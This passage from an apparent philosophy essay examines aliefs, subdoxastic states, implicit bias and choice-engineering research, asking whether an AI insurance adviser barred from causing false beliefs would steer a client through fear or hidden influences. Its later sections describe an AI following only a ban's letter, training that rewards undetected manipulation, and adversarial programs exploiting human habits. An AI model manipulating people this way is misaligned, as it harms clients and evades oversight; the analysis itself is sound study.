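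Gertler, in *Self-Knowledge and the Transparency of Belief*, treats both sides of the conflict as beliefs. Gertler distinguishes the judgment someone reaches by considering a question afresh from their standing beliefs, and the two can disagree. On this view, a nervous visitor to the walkway believes both that it is safe and that it is dangerous. David Hunter gives behaviour priority over judgment. He thinks that people can be alienated from a belief, meaning they still have it while judging it to be false.

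Schwitzgebel, in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, thinks these answers are too simple. In one of his examples, Kaipeng has become a Stoic and sincerely judges that death is not bad, but trembles on the battlefield. In another, Ben reads that the bridge on his way to work is closed, but drives towards it the next two mornings. Schwitzgebel compares Ben to a computer that tends to crash only after printing. Calling the computer simply stable or unstable would be misleading, and saying when it crashes is more helpful. Ben, likewise, is somewhere between believing and not believing that the bridge is closed. Schwitzgebel thinks that attributing two contradictory beliefs to such people only adds confusion.

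He also objects to how Gendler separates belief from habit. Someone who starts using a different car park may soon turn the right way on leaving the office without thinking about it, so habits can adjust to the facts quickly. But explicit judgments often depend more on a person's loyalties than on the evidence.

Rowbottom, in *How Might Degrees of Belief Shift?*, suggests that Kaipeng's credence that death is bad may simply change, perhaps from 0.1 in the barracks to 0.9 on the battlefield. He may always have been disposed to think death bad if it were imminent, and on the battlefield he learns that it is imminent. Or the noise and smoke may frighten him, and the fear may raise his credence without any new information. He might not notice the change, because people are often poor judges of how confident they are.

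Schwitzgebel objects that someone can have the reaction and make the opposite judgment at the same time. Rowbottom replies that credences may fluctuate too quickly for anyone to notice. This would be hard to test, and it seems strained in the wallet case, since Gendler was looking for her wallet while saying that she did not have it. But Rowbottom claims only that shifting credences are a plausible explanation of some cases.

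Albahari also thinks different cases need different explanations. A visitor who trembles on the walkway and then buys the souvenir photograph has an alief. Fiona, who has a phobia of heights and finds herself on the glass, feels and behaves just as she would if it were terribly unsafe. Albahari says Fiona believes both that the glass is safe and that it is not. To tell the cases apart, Albahari asks how the person would act and feel, leaving aside her considered judgments, if she really believed she was in danger. She has the belief if she already acts and feels that way, and an alief if fear only makes her hesitate while she does what someone who believed she was safe would do.

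### Does causing the reaction cause a false belief?

These philosophers were trying to explain conflicts between belief and behaviour. They did not discuss whether causing such a conflict is deception, so the answers in the following table are inferences from their theories that they might not accept. Suppose an agent deliberately frightens someone who is safe, and that person still sincerely says "it is safe".

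| Theory | What the frightened person believes | Has the agent caused a false belief? |
|---|---|---|
| Alief (Gendler) | That she is safe | No |
| Ordinary beliefs and desires (Kwong) | That she is safe, and whatever else explains her reaction | Only if the explanation includes a new false belief |
| Unconscious belief (Mandelbaum) | That she is safe and, unconsciously, that she is in danger | Yes |
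| Contradictory beliefs (Gertler) | That she is safe and that she is in danger | Yes |
| Belief follows behaviour (Hunter) | That she is in danger, if her behaviour generally fits this | Yes, in that case, and she has lost a true belief |
| In-between belief (Schwitzgebel) | Neither quite that she is safe nor quite that she is not | Not fully, but the agent may have weakened a true one |
| Shifting credence (Rowbottom) | It varies with her situation and mood | Only while her credence in danger is above the belief threshold |
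| Case by case (Albahari) | That she is safe and, if her fear guides what she does, also that she is in danger | Only if the fear is that strong |

Under Gendler's theory, the ban allows agents to cause any fear of this kind, while under Gertler's it forbids causing most of it. Under several other theories, the answer depends on how strong the fear is or how long it lasts. Two regulators could therefore agree on the ban's wording and on what happened but disagree about whether the agent had broken it.

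The agent's own theory of aliefs may also matter. An agent who accepts Gendler's theory can say that it intended to cause only an alief. If Mandelbaum is right, the state it meant to cause was a false belief, though the agent did not think of it as one. A ban that covers only intended false beliefs might then excuse the agent because it was wrong about how minds work.

In *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief*, Schwitzgebel defends using practical reasons to choose between theories of belief where the world does not divide neatly into types. Someone drafting a rule could use such reasons to choose the theory that protects people best, but the most protective theories forbid too much. On Gertler's view, the owners of the glass walkway deceive their nervous visitors if they built it to make people feel in danger and know that it will hold. A director who makes Charles believe that the slime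 is coming for him also deceives him. Both had willing customers, but the ban as worded makes no exception for consent. On Gendler's theory, the ban would not cover the owners or the director, but it would not cover someone who frightens an unwilling client either.

There may be no correct theory of these conflicts. Crane and Farkas (2022), in *The Limits of the Doxastic*, point out that rival accounts, including Gendler's, all assume that the unconscious causes of behaviour have a structure that more or less matches that of conscious judgment. If this assumption is false, there may be no fact about whether the frightened person has a second, hidden belief. There would then be no definite answer to whether the ban applies in her case, however much anyone learned about her mind.

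### Mara and the flooded kitchen

Suppose the adviser offers Mara a virtual-reality headset, tells her it will simulate her own kitchen flooding, and she agrees to try it. Water comes through the ceiling, the lights go out and the water rises past the cupboards. When she takes the headset off, her heart is pounding and the renewal form is in front of her. She still says the probability of a loss is 1%, and would bet at those odds, but she signs the form.

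This case has Gendler's three parts: the sight of rising water, panic and an urge to do something about it. But an alief only makes an action more likely, and signing a form to renew an insurance policy isn't an inherited reflex like flinching. Something else must connect the panic to the signature, and whether the adviser has broken the ban depends on what that is.

Mara may sign because she wants the dread to stop and believes that signing will help, which may well be true. This is the kind of explanation Kwong gives, and it doesn't require a false belief. She is partly paying her 400 for relief from a fear that the adviser gave her.

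It may instead be a credence. On Rowbottom's second mechanism, the panic could raise her credence in a loss from 1% to 3% for ten minutes, which is enough to make her renew. She might still say 1% because she hasn't noticed the change. By the next morning her credence is back at 1%, but she has already signed. The ban would cover this only if credences are beliefs, as Buchanan and Dogramaci hold.

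Or she may believe that the flood is coming without admitting it to herself. Albahari's question can help to distinguish these cases. If Mara really believed that a flood was coming, she would not only sign but also turn off the water, ring a plumber and carry the furniture upstairs. If she does none of these other things, she probably has only an alief, or at most the momentary state of someone who flicks a dead switch. So on this test, an adviser who frightens her just enough to get a signature is less likely to break the ban than one who frightens her into going home to turn off the water.

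Mandelbaum's argument about the celebrity's clothes suggests a second test. Suppose that, while Mara is still shaking, a plumber calls to say he has replaced all her pipes. If her fear disappears at once, it was responding to reasons as a belief does. If she keeps shaking, Gendler's description fits better. Neither result would be conclusive, because good news can calm people in other ways and beliefs can resist evidence.

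Schwitzgebel's answer would probably depend on how long the fear lasts. Ten minutes of panic, which is all the adviser needs, would leave most of Mara's dispositions as they were, so she would still believe the 1% figure. If she spent the next six months lying awake and saving for repairs, she would be in the in-between state described earlier.

Telling Mara more about the headset might not protect her. The adviser could say, "This is meant to frighten you into renewing," and the water would look just as real. The woman with the fast watch also knows its purpose, and she still hurries when she looks at it. But she set it fast to make herself do what she already thought best, whereas the adviser chose the headset to get Mara to buy something that, by her own figures, was not worth 400. This difference doesn't depend on whether Mara or the woman has a false belief.

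## Implicit associations and states a person cannot report

When Mara takes off the headset, she can at least tell that she is frightened. But people cannot report some of the states that affect what they think and do. *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States* (Stich, 1978) named a large group of these. "Doxastic" means "concerning belief", and a subdoxastic state helps to cause beliefs without being one. Stich was writing about psychology, not deception, but if he is right, an agent could obey a ban on causing false beliefs and still alter many states in people's minds.

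### Stich's two marks of belief

Stich begins with grammar. People who have seen a few examples of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences can sort new ones consistently, even if they have never studied grammar, but they cannot say how they do it. Stich supposes that their minds store information about the rules of their language, and that this information leads them to believe that a particular sentence is grammatical. They do not believe the rules themselves. If they did, linguists could ask them what the rules were.

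His next example is depth perception. Béla Julesz showed people two grids, one to each eye, each with 100 by 100 cells filled at random with black and white dots. When the grids were identical, people saw a flat pattern. When Julesz moved a patch of one grid sideways, the patch seemed to float in front of the rest or sink behind it. Their visual systems must have registered the difference between the grids, but they could report only that some dots looked nearer.

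E. H. Hess showed men two almost identical photographs of a young woman, one of which had been retouched to enlarge her pupils. The men regularly said she looked more attractive in the retouched photograph, but they could not say why, and most could not find any difference between the two.

According to Stich, beliefs differ in two ways from the hidden states in these examples. One is access, meaning that normal adults who believe something can become aware of believing it and will usually say so if asked. Stich allows for the unconscious beliefs of psychoanalysis, provided something is blocking access the person would otherwise have.

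The other feature is inferential integration, a state's ability to combine with a person's other beliefs to yield new ones. Suppose you believe that if a certain rule belongs to English grammar, then the linguist Noam Chomsky is mistaken. If you also believe that the rule belongs to English grammar, you will probably conclude that Chomsky is mistaken. But if the rule is only stored in the part of your mind that processes speech, you will not draw that conclusion. Beliefs are also easier to acquire. You could come to believe that a dot had moved on your left retina because a scientist told you so or you read it off an instrument, but probably nothing you believed could make your visual system register the movement.

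Stich finds the pupil case the least clear of the three. Some of Hess's men might have noticed the pupils if someone had asked about them, and most ordinary beliefs also stay out of mind until a question brings them up. Stich answers that asking someone for their mother's maiden name brings back a belief they already had, whereas asking a man about the pupils makes him form a new one. Until he does, the information about the pupils is isolated from his beliefs, so if he thought that the woman's earlobes were larger in the retouched photograph, he would not conclude that several of her features were larger.

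### Are these states beliefs after all?

The philosopher Gilbert Harman had in effect rejected this distinction in a 1973 book. People judge how far away things are partly from how surfaces overlap and how textures become finer with distance. Harman thought it natural to call this inference, just as people say that a computer infers things. He also held that inference starts from beliefs. This process starts when light stimulates the retina, so he concluded there is some reason to call the stimulation itself a belief.

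Harman's view would extend a false-belief ban to misleading inputs to the eyes and ears, whatever the person went on to think. Stich agrees that perception may involve inference, but sees no reason to assume that only beliefs can take part in it. He also says Harman has trouble specifying what the perceiver believes. The belief can't be that her retina is being stimulated in a certain way, because she may know nothing about retinas. Harman replied that it might be impossible to put the belief's content into words. If so, a regulator could never apply the ban to such a state, because nobody can tell whether a belief is false without knowing its content.

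In a blog post also called *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, Declan Smithies (2019) keeps the distinction but bases it on conscious access alone. For Smithies, to believe something is to be disposed to judge it true when you consider the question. This is meant to explain why people can be irrational in what they believe but not in their subdoxastic states. A linguist who rejects a rule that her own speech system follows is mistaken about grammar but not inconsistent.

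Smithies tests this proposal with one case of access without integration and one of the reverse. In the first, you would judge on reflection that the rule belongs to English, and you believe that Chomsky is mistaken if it does, yet you don't conclude that he is mistaken. This seems irrational, which suggests that you do believe the rule belongs to English, even though the belief is isolated. In the second, you would not judge that the rule belongs to English, but you still conclude that Chomsky is mistaken. This also seems irrational. Smithies infers that you don't believe the rule belongs to English, because that belief would have justified the conclusion.

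Integration without access matters more for the ban. Suppose the adviser could plant in Mara's mind the premise that her street floods every spring, so that she reasoned from it but could never become aware of it. Smithies would say that she doesn't believe the premise, so the adviser has not broken the ban unless her reasoning leads her to a false conclusion that she can report. Mandelbaum, who thinks that buyers of a celebrity's clothes reason from unconscious beliefs, would probably say that the adviser has already given her a false belief. Stich's account does not settle the matter, because the premise has one of his marks of belief, integration, but lacks the other, access. He suspected that the two marks go together for some underlying reason, but did not know what it was.

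### Changing a preference without a falsehood

An agent can influence someone through a subdoxastic state even when that state and the belief it produces are both accurate. In Hess's experiment, the men detected without realizing it that the woman's pupils were larger in the retouched photograph, and this led them to believe, correctly, that she looked more attractive to them.

Suppose Mara's adviser retouches the portrait in the firm's brochure in the same way. Mara warms to the adviser and renews partly because she would like to stay in touch. If she inferred from the pleasant face that the adviser was honest, and the adviser was not, she would have a false belief. But she can like the face without concluding anything from it, and then the ban does not cover the retouching, even if the retouching is why she pays 400 for something worth 200.

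Wording can have a similar effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* cites evidence that patients are more likely to choose an operation when told its survival rate than when told its death rate. A patient may know that 90% survival means 10% mortality and still feel better about the operation after hearing the first figure.

Influence through subdoxastic states can also cause false beliefs. An artist could use the effect that Julesz discovered to make a solid wall look like an open doorway. A visitor who believed her eyes would falsely believe that there was a doorway. The wall's appearance would be her evidence, although she could not explain how her visual system had produced it. This is a familiar kind of deception. It is harder to classify a false belief that someone causes without giving any evidence for it.

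### Blue pills and the meaning of deception

Cohen (2018), in *Manipulation and Deception*, describes a drug company that makes its tranquillisers blue because it knows people associate blue with calm. The public comes to think, wrongly, that the pills are stronger than a rival's otherwise identical orange ones. In another of Cohen's cases, someone selling a house fills it with the scent of fresh pine, and buyers overestimate its value. Both sellers intend to cause a false belief and succeed, which counts as deception on the traditional definition, but Cohen thinks they have only manipulated their customers.

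On Cohen's account, a deceiver gives false information to a person whose judgment is working normally, while a manipulator makes the judgment itself work badly. Cohen therefore counts something as deception only if the deceiver conveys a falsehood, openly or by implication, and the victim's false belief results directly from accepting it. Packing a bag, in Kant's example, can convey a falsehood because people know what packing usually means and could put it into words, such as "I am going on a journey." No such sentence corresponds to a colour or a smell, so the blue of a pill conveys no claim that could be true or false.

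Cohen's account of deception excludes much that other definitions include. On this account, a doctor who gives a patient an overwhelming amount of accurate detail, expecting the patient to misunderstand, does not deceive. Nor does a shopkeeper who charges card users 3% more but calls the difference a discount for cash, so that customers wrongly think the shop is cheaper than the one next door. In another of Cohen's cases, a speaker tells a lie so implausible that the listener does not take the speaker's word for it. But the listener reasons that nobody would dare to say such a thing unless it were true, and so believes it, as the speaker planned. Cohen calls this manipulation rather than deception, because the listener went wrong by misjudging how bold the speaker was.

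Fallis (2024), in *Deceiving versus manipulating*, replies that Cohen's definition leaves out clear cases of deception. The bold liar seems to be one, since the liar tells a lie to make someone believe it. Fallis instead defines deception in terms of evidence. Wehofsits (2023), in *The relationship between self‐deception and other‐deception*, gives a version of this idea. In her version, deceivers provide evidence that they think is fake or insufficient, and their victims form a belief based on it. The bold liar's apparent confidence is misleading evidence, so this definition could count the lie as deception.

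An evidence-based definition is harder to apply to the pills. A buyer might reason that manufacturers reserve blue for their strongest tranquillisers, in which case she is treating the colour as evidence. Or the colour might just make the pills seem calming to her, in which case she has no evidence and the company has not deceived her. The company may not know or care which happens.

Fallis agrees with Cohen that people can intentionally cause false beliefs without deceiving anyone, and thinks this happens even more often than Cohen suggests, especially online. But Fallis disputes Cohen's claim that deception is normally worse than manipulation, objecting that it would make much of what now happens on the internet morally better than old-fashioned deception.

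Cohen's moral argument relies on the premise that duties to help are generally weaker than duties to refrain. Not conveying falsehoods is a duty to refrain, whereas making sure that other people reason well is at most a duty to help. Cohen adds that nobody could avoid manipulation altogether. A pill has to be some colour, for example, and its colour, size, name and leaflet wording may all affect what buyers think. A company that tried to explain every such effect would only confuse people.

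This is a good defence of a company that makes its pills blue because blue dye is cheap, but a weak one of a company that chooses blue in order to mislead. The second company only needs to refrain from choosing a colour for that purpose, which is no more demanding than refraining from a lie. It doesn't need to explain anything or help anyone reason.

Vladimir Krstić argues that an influence can both impair someone's reasoning and deceive them, so he rejects this case for abandoning the traditional definition. In his view, the company deceives someone if it intentionally causes them to have a false belief. Krstić (2025), in *Deception and Self-Deception*, has since extended the definition. He no longer holds, as he once did with Saville, that deception is a kind of manipulation, and argues that something is deceptive if it misleads and its function is to mislead. That function can come from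 an intention, natural selection or a similar process. For example, a hog-nosed snake that plays dead deceives predators without intending to.

Krstić's wider definition could cover a company that never thinks about its customers' beliefs. Suppose the company tries six colours and keeps blue because it sells best, which it does because it makes people overestimate the pills. Blue stayed in use because it misled buyers, so its function is arguably to mislead. The company would then be deceiving people under this definition, although nobody there intended to.

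Here is how the three definitions would affect the simple rule "do not deceive". The verdicts are inferences from what each philosopher says about deception.

| Philosopher | What deception requires | Making pills blue in order to mislead | What the rule would cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen | A stated or implied falsehood that directly causes a false belief | Not deception | False messages, but not influence that works by distorting judgment |
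| Fallis | Misleading evidence | Not deception, unless the colour serves as evidence | Misleading evidence of any kind, but not false beliefs caused without it |
| Krstić | Something that misleads and has the function of misleading | Deception | Every successful attempt to cause a false belief, and some cases where nobody intended one |

A ban on causing false beliefs, rather than on deception, covers the blue pills whichever view is right. Someone drafting a rule therefore has a reason to use this wording, since an adviser who had promised only not to deceive could cite Cohen to defend the scented house. But neither wording covers the retouched portrait, because Mara believes nothing false about it.

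### Do implicit associations affect behaviour?

The largest body of evidence on whether hidden influences work concerns implicit associations, which are learned links between concepts or between a concept and an evaluation. Psychologists usually measure them with the Implicit Association Test, in which people sort words or pictures as fast as they can by pressing one of two keys. If Mara sorts faster when "insurance" shares a key with pleasant words than when it shares one with unpleasant words, researchers infer that she associates insurance with pleasant things.

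Philosophers disagree about what such a link is. Gendler would call it an alief, and others would call it an unconscious belief. Sherman and Klein (2021), in *The Four Deadly Sins of Implicit Attitude Research*, warn that researchers have too readily assumed that an indirect test must be measuring something automatic and associative. *The role of recoding in implicit social cognition* (2021) describes a model in which the results also depend on how hard people try to be accurate and on shortcuts they find to simplify the task. In 2014, Adam Hahn and colleagues found that people could predict their own results fairly well. At least some implicit associations therefore seem to be things people can report if someone asks the right question, like the pupils in Hess's photographs.

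An adviser who wanted to use these associations would need to know whether changing them changes what people do. *A Meta-Analysis of Procedures to Change Implicit Measures* (Forscher, Lai and colleagues, 2019) combined 492 studies with 87,418 participants. The studies used many methods and covered topics ranging from race and gender to self-esteem and moral identity. Scores on implicit tests changed, but often by less than 0.3 standard deviations. A change of 0.3 standard deviations would move someone from the middle of a group to above about 62% of it.

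The effect on behaviour was smaller still, and Forscher and colleagues describe it as generally trivial. Changes in implicit scores did not explain the changes that did occur in behaviour or stated attitudes. The procedures that changed implicit scores most were those that paired concepts together, gave people goals or mentally tired them with another task. Making people feel threatened or putting them in a particular mood changed the scores least. The true effects on implicit measures may be even weaker, because statistical checks suggested that the published results were inflated.

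This does not prove that implicit associations have no effect. Most of the studies used a single short session, and many of the participants were students. The procedures may have changed how people performed on the test without changing the underlying associations, or may have changed the associations too little to matter. Calvin Lai, one of the researchers, says in Neuroscience News' *Change the bias, change the behavior?* that the existing studies cannot distinguish between the possible explanations.

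Whatever the procedures change, the effect does not seem to last. In 2016, Lai and other colleagues published tests of nine methods of reducing implicit racial preferences, with 6,321 participants. All nine worked immediately, but none still had an effect when the researchers retested participants several hours to several days later. Mara's adviser would need the effect to last only a few minutes, so its fading would protect her less than it protects people whose decisions take longer.

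The evidence that implicit scores are related to behaviour is stronger than the evidence that changing the scores changes behaviour. Kurdi, Seitchik and colleagues (2018), in *Relationship Between the Implicit Association Test and Intergroup Behavior*, combined 217 reports covering about 36,000 people and found significant correlations between the scores and how people treated members of other groups. But Meissner, Grigutsch and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting Behavior With Implicit Measures*, conclude that the scores predict behaviour only weakly and add almost nothing to predictions based on what people say about themselves. If so, an adviser could learn more about Mara by asking her what she thinks of insurance than by timing her key presses, and could probably change her mind more easily by talking to her.

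### Messages people do not notice

The reputation of subliminal messages, which are too brief or faint to notice, comes largely from a hoax. In 1957, the market researcher James Vicary claimed to have raised sales of popcorn and Coca-Cola at an American cinema by flashing instructions on the screen during films, but he later admitted that it had been a gimmick.

Later experiments found more modest effects. In 2006, Johan Karremans and colleagues flashed the name of an iced tea brand at people during a computer task. This made them more likely to choose that brand afterwards, but only if they were already thirsty. The message seems to have steered a desire they already had.

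In 1991, Anthony Greenwald and colleagues tested commercial self-help tapes with subliminal messages that supposedly improved either memory or self-esteem. They gave the tapes to 237 people but swapped the labels on some tapes. After a month of use, neither kind of tape had the effect its makers claimed, yet more than a third of the listeners thought they had improved in whatever the label promised. This false belief came from the label, which everyone could read, rather than the hidden messages, so an ordinary ban on causing false beliefs would have covered it.

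Cohen explains the power of jingles by evaluative conditioning, in which people come to like something because they have repeatedly encountered it alongside things they already like. This effect is well established when people notice the pairing, but more doubtful when they don't. In a 2001 study, Michael Olson and Russell Fazio asked people to watch for certain targets in a stream of images. Some of the other images paired cartoon characters with pleasant or unpleasant words and pictures. People seemed to prefer the character paired with the pleasant words and pictures, even if they had not noticed the pairings.

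Tal Moran and colleagues repeated this experiment in 2021 with 1,478 adults. They found a small effect when they used the original method to exclude people who had noticed the pairings, but the effect disappeared when they used three other methods. The original result may have come from participants who were more aware of the pairings than the researchers realised.

None of this helps an adviser who hopes to influence Mara through messages she cannot perceive. Hess's photographs suggest a more promising approach, since the men could see the pupils but did not realise the pupils were influencing them.

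### Finishing someone else's sentences

AI writing assistants also work openly, suggesting how a sentence might continue as someone types, and the writer can accept or ignore each suggestion. *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* (2026), published in *Science Advances*, reports two preregistered experiments with 2,582 participants who wrote about important social issues. The researchers set the assistant to make suggestions favouring one side.

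In a survey afterwards, people who had used the assistant held attitudes closer to the position its suggestions favoured. Most did not realise that the suggestions were biased or had influenced them. Warning people about the bias before or after they wrote did not reduce the effect.

To test whether some participants had simply learned new arguments from the suggestions, the researchers showed similar suggestions to other people as ordinary text, which had a weaker effect. An earlier version of the paper, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, attributed the difference partly to people working the assistant's views into their own writing. In the published version, the researchers conclude only that bringing biased information to mind cannot fully explain the effect.

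Unlike Stich's speakers, who cannot state the rules of their own grammar, these participants reported their new attitudes in the survey. They could presumably reason from them as well, so the attitudes had both of Stich's marks of belief. But most participants could not report where the attitudes had come from, just as Hess's men knew which photograph they preferred but not why.

The ban therefore applies to only some of these attitudes. If the assistant's operator intended a participant to believe a false claim about, say, crime rates, and the participant did, the operator has broken the ban. But a participant who comes to favour a policy may not believe anything false, unless there are facts about which policies are right and the operator has led the participant away from them.

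A defender of the ban could look for a false belief about the writing itself. The assistant has caused such a belief if someone finishes an essay wrongly thinking "this is what I have always thought", but a person who never wonders where the view came from is only ignorant of its source. Both are unaware of the influence, so the finding that most people were unaware does not show that most had a false belief.

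*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2024) reports a related effect on questions that do have right answers. Participants judged whether the faces in a set of 12 looked more sad or more happy overall, then saw a biased AI system's answer. When the system disagreed with them, they changed their answer about a third of the time. Working with it also made their own judgments more biased. A participant who wrongly decides that the faces are mostly sad has a false belief, so the ban would cover an agent who tried to cause that error, even if the participant could not tell how the agent did it.

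The warnings in the writing experiments may have failed because people can dismiss what someone else has told them more easily than what they have written themselves. By the time warned participants answered the survey, the biased sentences were part of their own essays. Other influences can also persist after people are told about them. Cohen's example is open-label placebos, which seem to help some patients even though their doctors have told them the pills contain no active drug.

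Suppose Mara decides not to renew, and the insurer asks her on its website to explain why in a few sentences. Whenever she pauses, the site suggests a true continuation, such as "although a burst pipe would ruin the kitchen" or "although I would sleep better with cover". She accepts some of these and rejects others. By the end she has changed her mind and says peace of mind is worth an extra 200 to her.

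It was not worth that much to her an hour earlier. But if she now sincerely values it that much, what she says is true, and the website has helped to make it true. A regulator who questioned her would find that she knew the price, the size of the loss and the 1%, and could give a sensible reason for her choice.

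## Would an agent that models people as mechanisms prefer these routes?

An adviser that obeys a ban on causing false beliefs could still give Mara the figures and let her decide. But there is an argument that an AI adviser would tend to do something else, because of how it would choose its actions and predict her behaviour. The argument has three premises.

1. An agent that pursues a goal under a ban takes the most effective action that the ban permits.
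2. A mechanistic model of a person predicts what they will do from inputs and internal states. It treats any input that changes behaviour as a possible means and gives belief no special place.
3. Some inputs that the ban permits work about as well as those it forbids.

If these are all true, an agent with a mechanistic model of people will tend to use sub-belief influence.

Suppose an AI adviser has dealt with thousands of clients like Mara and can estimate how likely she is to renew after each of four actions. The percentages here are invented.

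| What the adviser does | Chance that Mara renews | Does the ban permit it? |
|---|---|---|
| Tells her that the probability of a loss is 5% | 70% | No |
| Shows her the flood in the headset | 60% | Yes, if her fear is only an alief |
| Leaves the photograph of a flooded kitchen on the desk | 24% | Yes |
| Explains the price and the 1% figure clearly | 20% | Yes |

If lying is banned, the adviser switches from the lie to the headset, and the chance that Mara renews falls by only ten percentage points. A human seller might never have considered the headset, because someone who asks what Mara would have to believe in order to renew, and who may not lie to her, will look only for true things to tell her.

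### Following the letter of the ban

The premise about bans is nearly true by definition, because it assumes an agent that follows only the letter of the ban. An agent that wants only renewals, and avoids lies only because a rule forbids them, will do whatever else brings in the most renewals. Most people don't treat rules this way. A trainee whose manager tells her not to lie to customers doesn't conclude that she may terrify them, because she can see what the rule is for. If the adviser cared even moderately about whether Mara would later be glad of her decision, it would find the headset much less appealing, even if no rule covered it.

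This assumption is less unfair than it sounds. Barrington recommended absolute prohibitions because developers can't be sure what goals a system has. If they knew that a system cared about Mara's judgment, they would hardly need the ban, so the ban matters most for systems that might obey its wording but ignore its purpose.

Training could also produce this behaviour in a system that has no attitude to rules. If a developer rewards renewals and penalises the lies it detects, training strengthens any behaviour that raises renewals without being penalised. The drug company that tried six colours and kept the best-selling one could end up selling blue pills in much the same way.

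A cautious agent might avoid anything the ban could cover. The headset gives Mara a false belief on Gertler's theory but not on Gendler's. An adviser that was unsure which theory was right, and that avoided any serious risk of breaking the ban, would not use the headset. It could still use the photograph, which fewer theories count as deceptive.

### An adversary trained on people's choices

*Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020) is an early demonstration of what an agent can do with a mechanistic model. Participants repeatedly chose between two squares on a screen, and after each choice a smiling or sad face showed whether they had earned a reward. Before each choice, a program called the adversary decided whether each square would carry a reward. It was designed to make people choose one of the squares, the target, as often as possible. It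 had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the game, so it couldn't put a reward on the target every time.

To build the adversary, the researchers first fitted a recurrent neural network to the choices of 484 people who had already played. The network kept a running summary of the game, in at most ten numbers, and used it to predict which square a person would choose next. The adversary then trained by playing repeatedly against this network, earning a point each time the network chose the target. When 157 new people played against the trained adversary, they chose the target 70% of the time, although both squares carried the same number of rewards.

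In simulated games, the adversary began by repeatedly assigning rewards to the target. Once the player had settled on the target, the adversary assigned rewards to the other square, where the player was unlikely to find them. Dezfouli and colleagues call this "burning" the rewards. If the player did try the other square, the adversary briefly assigned rewards to the target more often. One simulated player tended to return to the target after a single unrewarded try of the other square, so the adversary placed a reward on the other square immediately after each such try.

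The adversary therefore kept to its limit of 25 rewards per square while making most of the other square's rewards worthless to the player. The software enforced the limit, but an agent that followed only the letter of a rule would behave the same way.

### Did the players have false beliefs?

The adversary used the network's summary and predictions, the trial number and a count of the rewards it had used so far. None of these inputs was labelled as a belief, but the players may still have formed false beliefs.

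Suppose a player chose the target 70 times and earned 20 rewards, and chose the other square 30 times and earned three. She was rewarded on 29% of her target choices and 10% of her other choices, though each square had rewards on 25 of the 100 trials. She would be wrong to conclude that the target had more rewards, but right to conclude that she was rewarded more often when she chose it. She might even be right to think that the target was the better choice on the next trial, because the adversary tended to put rewards on the other square when she was unlikely to choose it. Dezfouli and colleagues measured what people chose, so we can't tell from their results which of these things people believed.

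In a second, cleaner example, people saw 350 shapes one after another and had to press the space bar for the common kind, which made up 90% of the total, but not for the rare kind. An adversary could change only the order of the shapes. With its order, 139 people made an average of 11.7 mistakes, only about two more than the 9.5 made when the order was random. People who press the bar for a rare shape usually know they shouldn't, but have got into the habit of pressing. The adversary exploited that habit without misinforming anyone.

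The third task was a trust game. In each of ten rounds, a participant received 20 units of money and could send some of it to a trustee. The experimenters tripled the amount sent, and the trustee decided how much to return. An adversary playing as the trustee for profit returned a lot at first, much less once people were investing, and nothing in the last round. The high early returns encouraged people to expect more of the same, so this looks like ordinary deception about what the adversary was going to do.

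The same method therefore exploited a habit in one game and a false expectation in another. The argument is right that a mechanistic model gives belief no special place, but an agent using such a model therefore has no reason to avoid exploiting false beliefs either.

It also means that the agent can't follow the ban unaided. If it represents Mara only as inputs, internal numbers and actions, it can't tell which of its actions would give her a false belief. It needs a second model, or an outside monitor, that represents beliefs and rejects actions that would give her false ones. The agent then takes the most effective action that isn't rejected. That action might influence her below the level of belief, but it might equally give her a false belief that the second model or monitor fails to recognise.

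### Choice engineering

The game with two squares comes from Dan and Loewenstein's *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (2019), which defines choice engineering as the use of quantitative models to shape people's choices. Choice architecture, a term the paper credits to the economist Richard Thaler, relies instead on general psychological principles, such as the lasting effect of first impressions. A choice architect might put all the target square's rewards at the start of the game and all the other square's rewards at the end. A choice engineer can search the roughly 6 × 10⁴⁶ possible reward schedules for the one that a model predicts will work best.

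Dan and Loewenstein tested this on simulated players that used Q-learning, a standard model in which a player keeps a running estimate of each option's payoff and usually chooses the option with the higher estimate.

| How the designer allocated the rewards | Share of choices that went to the target |
|---|---|
| Architect's rule of thumb | 55% |
| Fixed schedule, based on the correct model of the player | 64% |
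| Fixed schedule, based on a different model | 53% |
| Schedule that adapted to each choice, based on the correct model | 70% |
| Schedule that adapted to each choice, based on a different model | 52% |

An engineer with the wrong model did worse than an architect with a rule of thumb. Similarly, when Dezfouli and colleagues tested an adversary trained on Q-learning against the network fitted to real people, it got the target chosen only 58% of the time. An agent therefore gains little from a mechanistic model of people unless the model is good.

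Dan and Loewenstein also invited other researchers to compete at steering real people, and published accounts of the result seem to disagree. Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein (2025), in *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models*, report that engineering was the most successful approach. According to Technion UK's *Beyond intuition* (2025), the best schedule beat those based on Q-learning or intuition by using CATIE, a model that combines people's average past rewards with tendencies such as inertia and exploration. But Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025), in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*, report that their own algorithm, which came from a psychological hunch, beat every other entry.

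This is probably because the competition had separate tracks for schedules fixed in advance and programs that adapted to the player. *Behind RaCaS*, the winning team's account on Springer Nature Communities, reports about 64% for their best fixed schedule, which was not significantly different from the winner of that track, and 69.8% for their adaptive program.

The program set the target's rewards in a pattern that players could follow, with longer gaps between rewards as they stuck with it. If they switched, the pattern became less predictable for a while. The team had the idea when colleagues who tried earlier versions kept saying they had worked out the logic. These colleagues did have a belief about the game. They were right if they thought there was a pattern, but wrong if they thought following it was the best way to earn rewards.

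The competition is evidence that an agent can discover powerful ways of steering people without modelling them as mechanisms. Shani-Narkiss and his colleagues thought about what people enjoy, and did as well with real players as Dezfouli's adversary had. Shopkeepers also put jars at eye level without a mechanistic model of their customers. Such a model mainly adds the ability to search through inputs nobody would think of trying, and to adjust them to the individual.

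George, Iyer and colleagues, in *Attractor Inversion*, studied how this kind of steering works in the two-option game and the space-bar task. They used networks with only four internal units, small enough to map how a person's tendencies change over time. An attractor is a point on this map towards which a tendency drifts. In the two-option game, the attractor for unrewarded choices was −0.24 in normal play and +1.11 under the adversary. If these are the log-odds of choosing the favoured option, they correspond to probabilities of about 44% and 75%. Under the adversary, players would then have drifted towards that option even when it earned them nothing.

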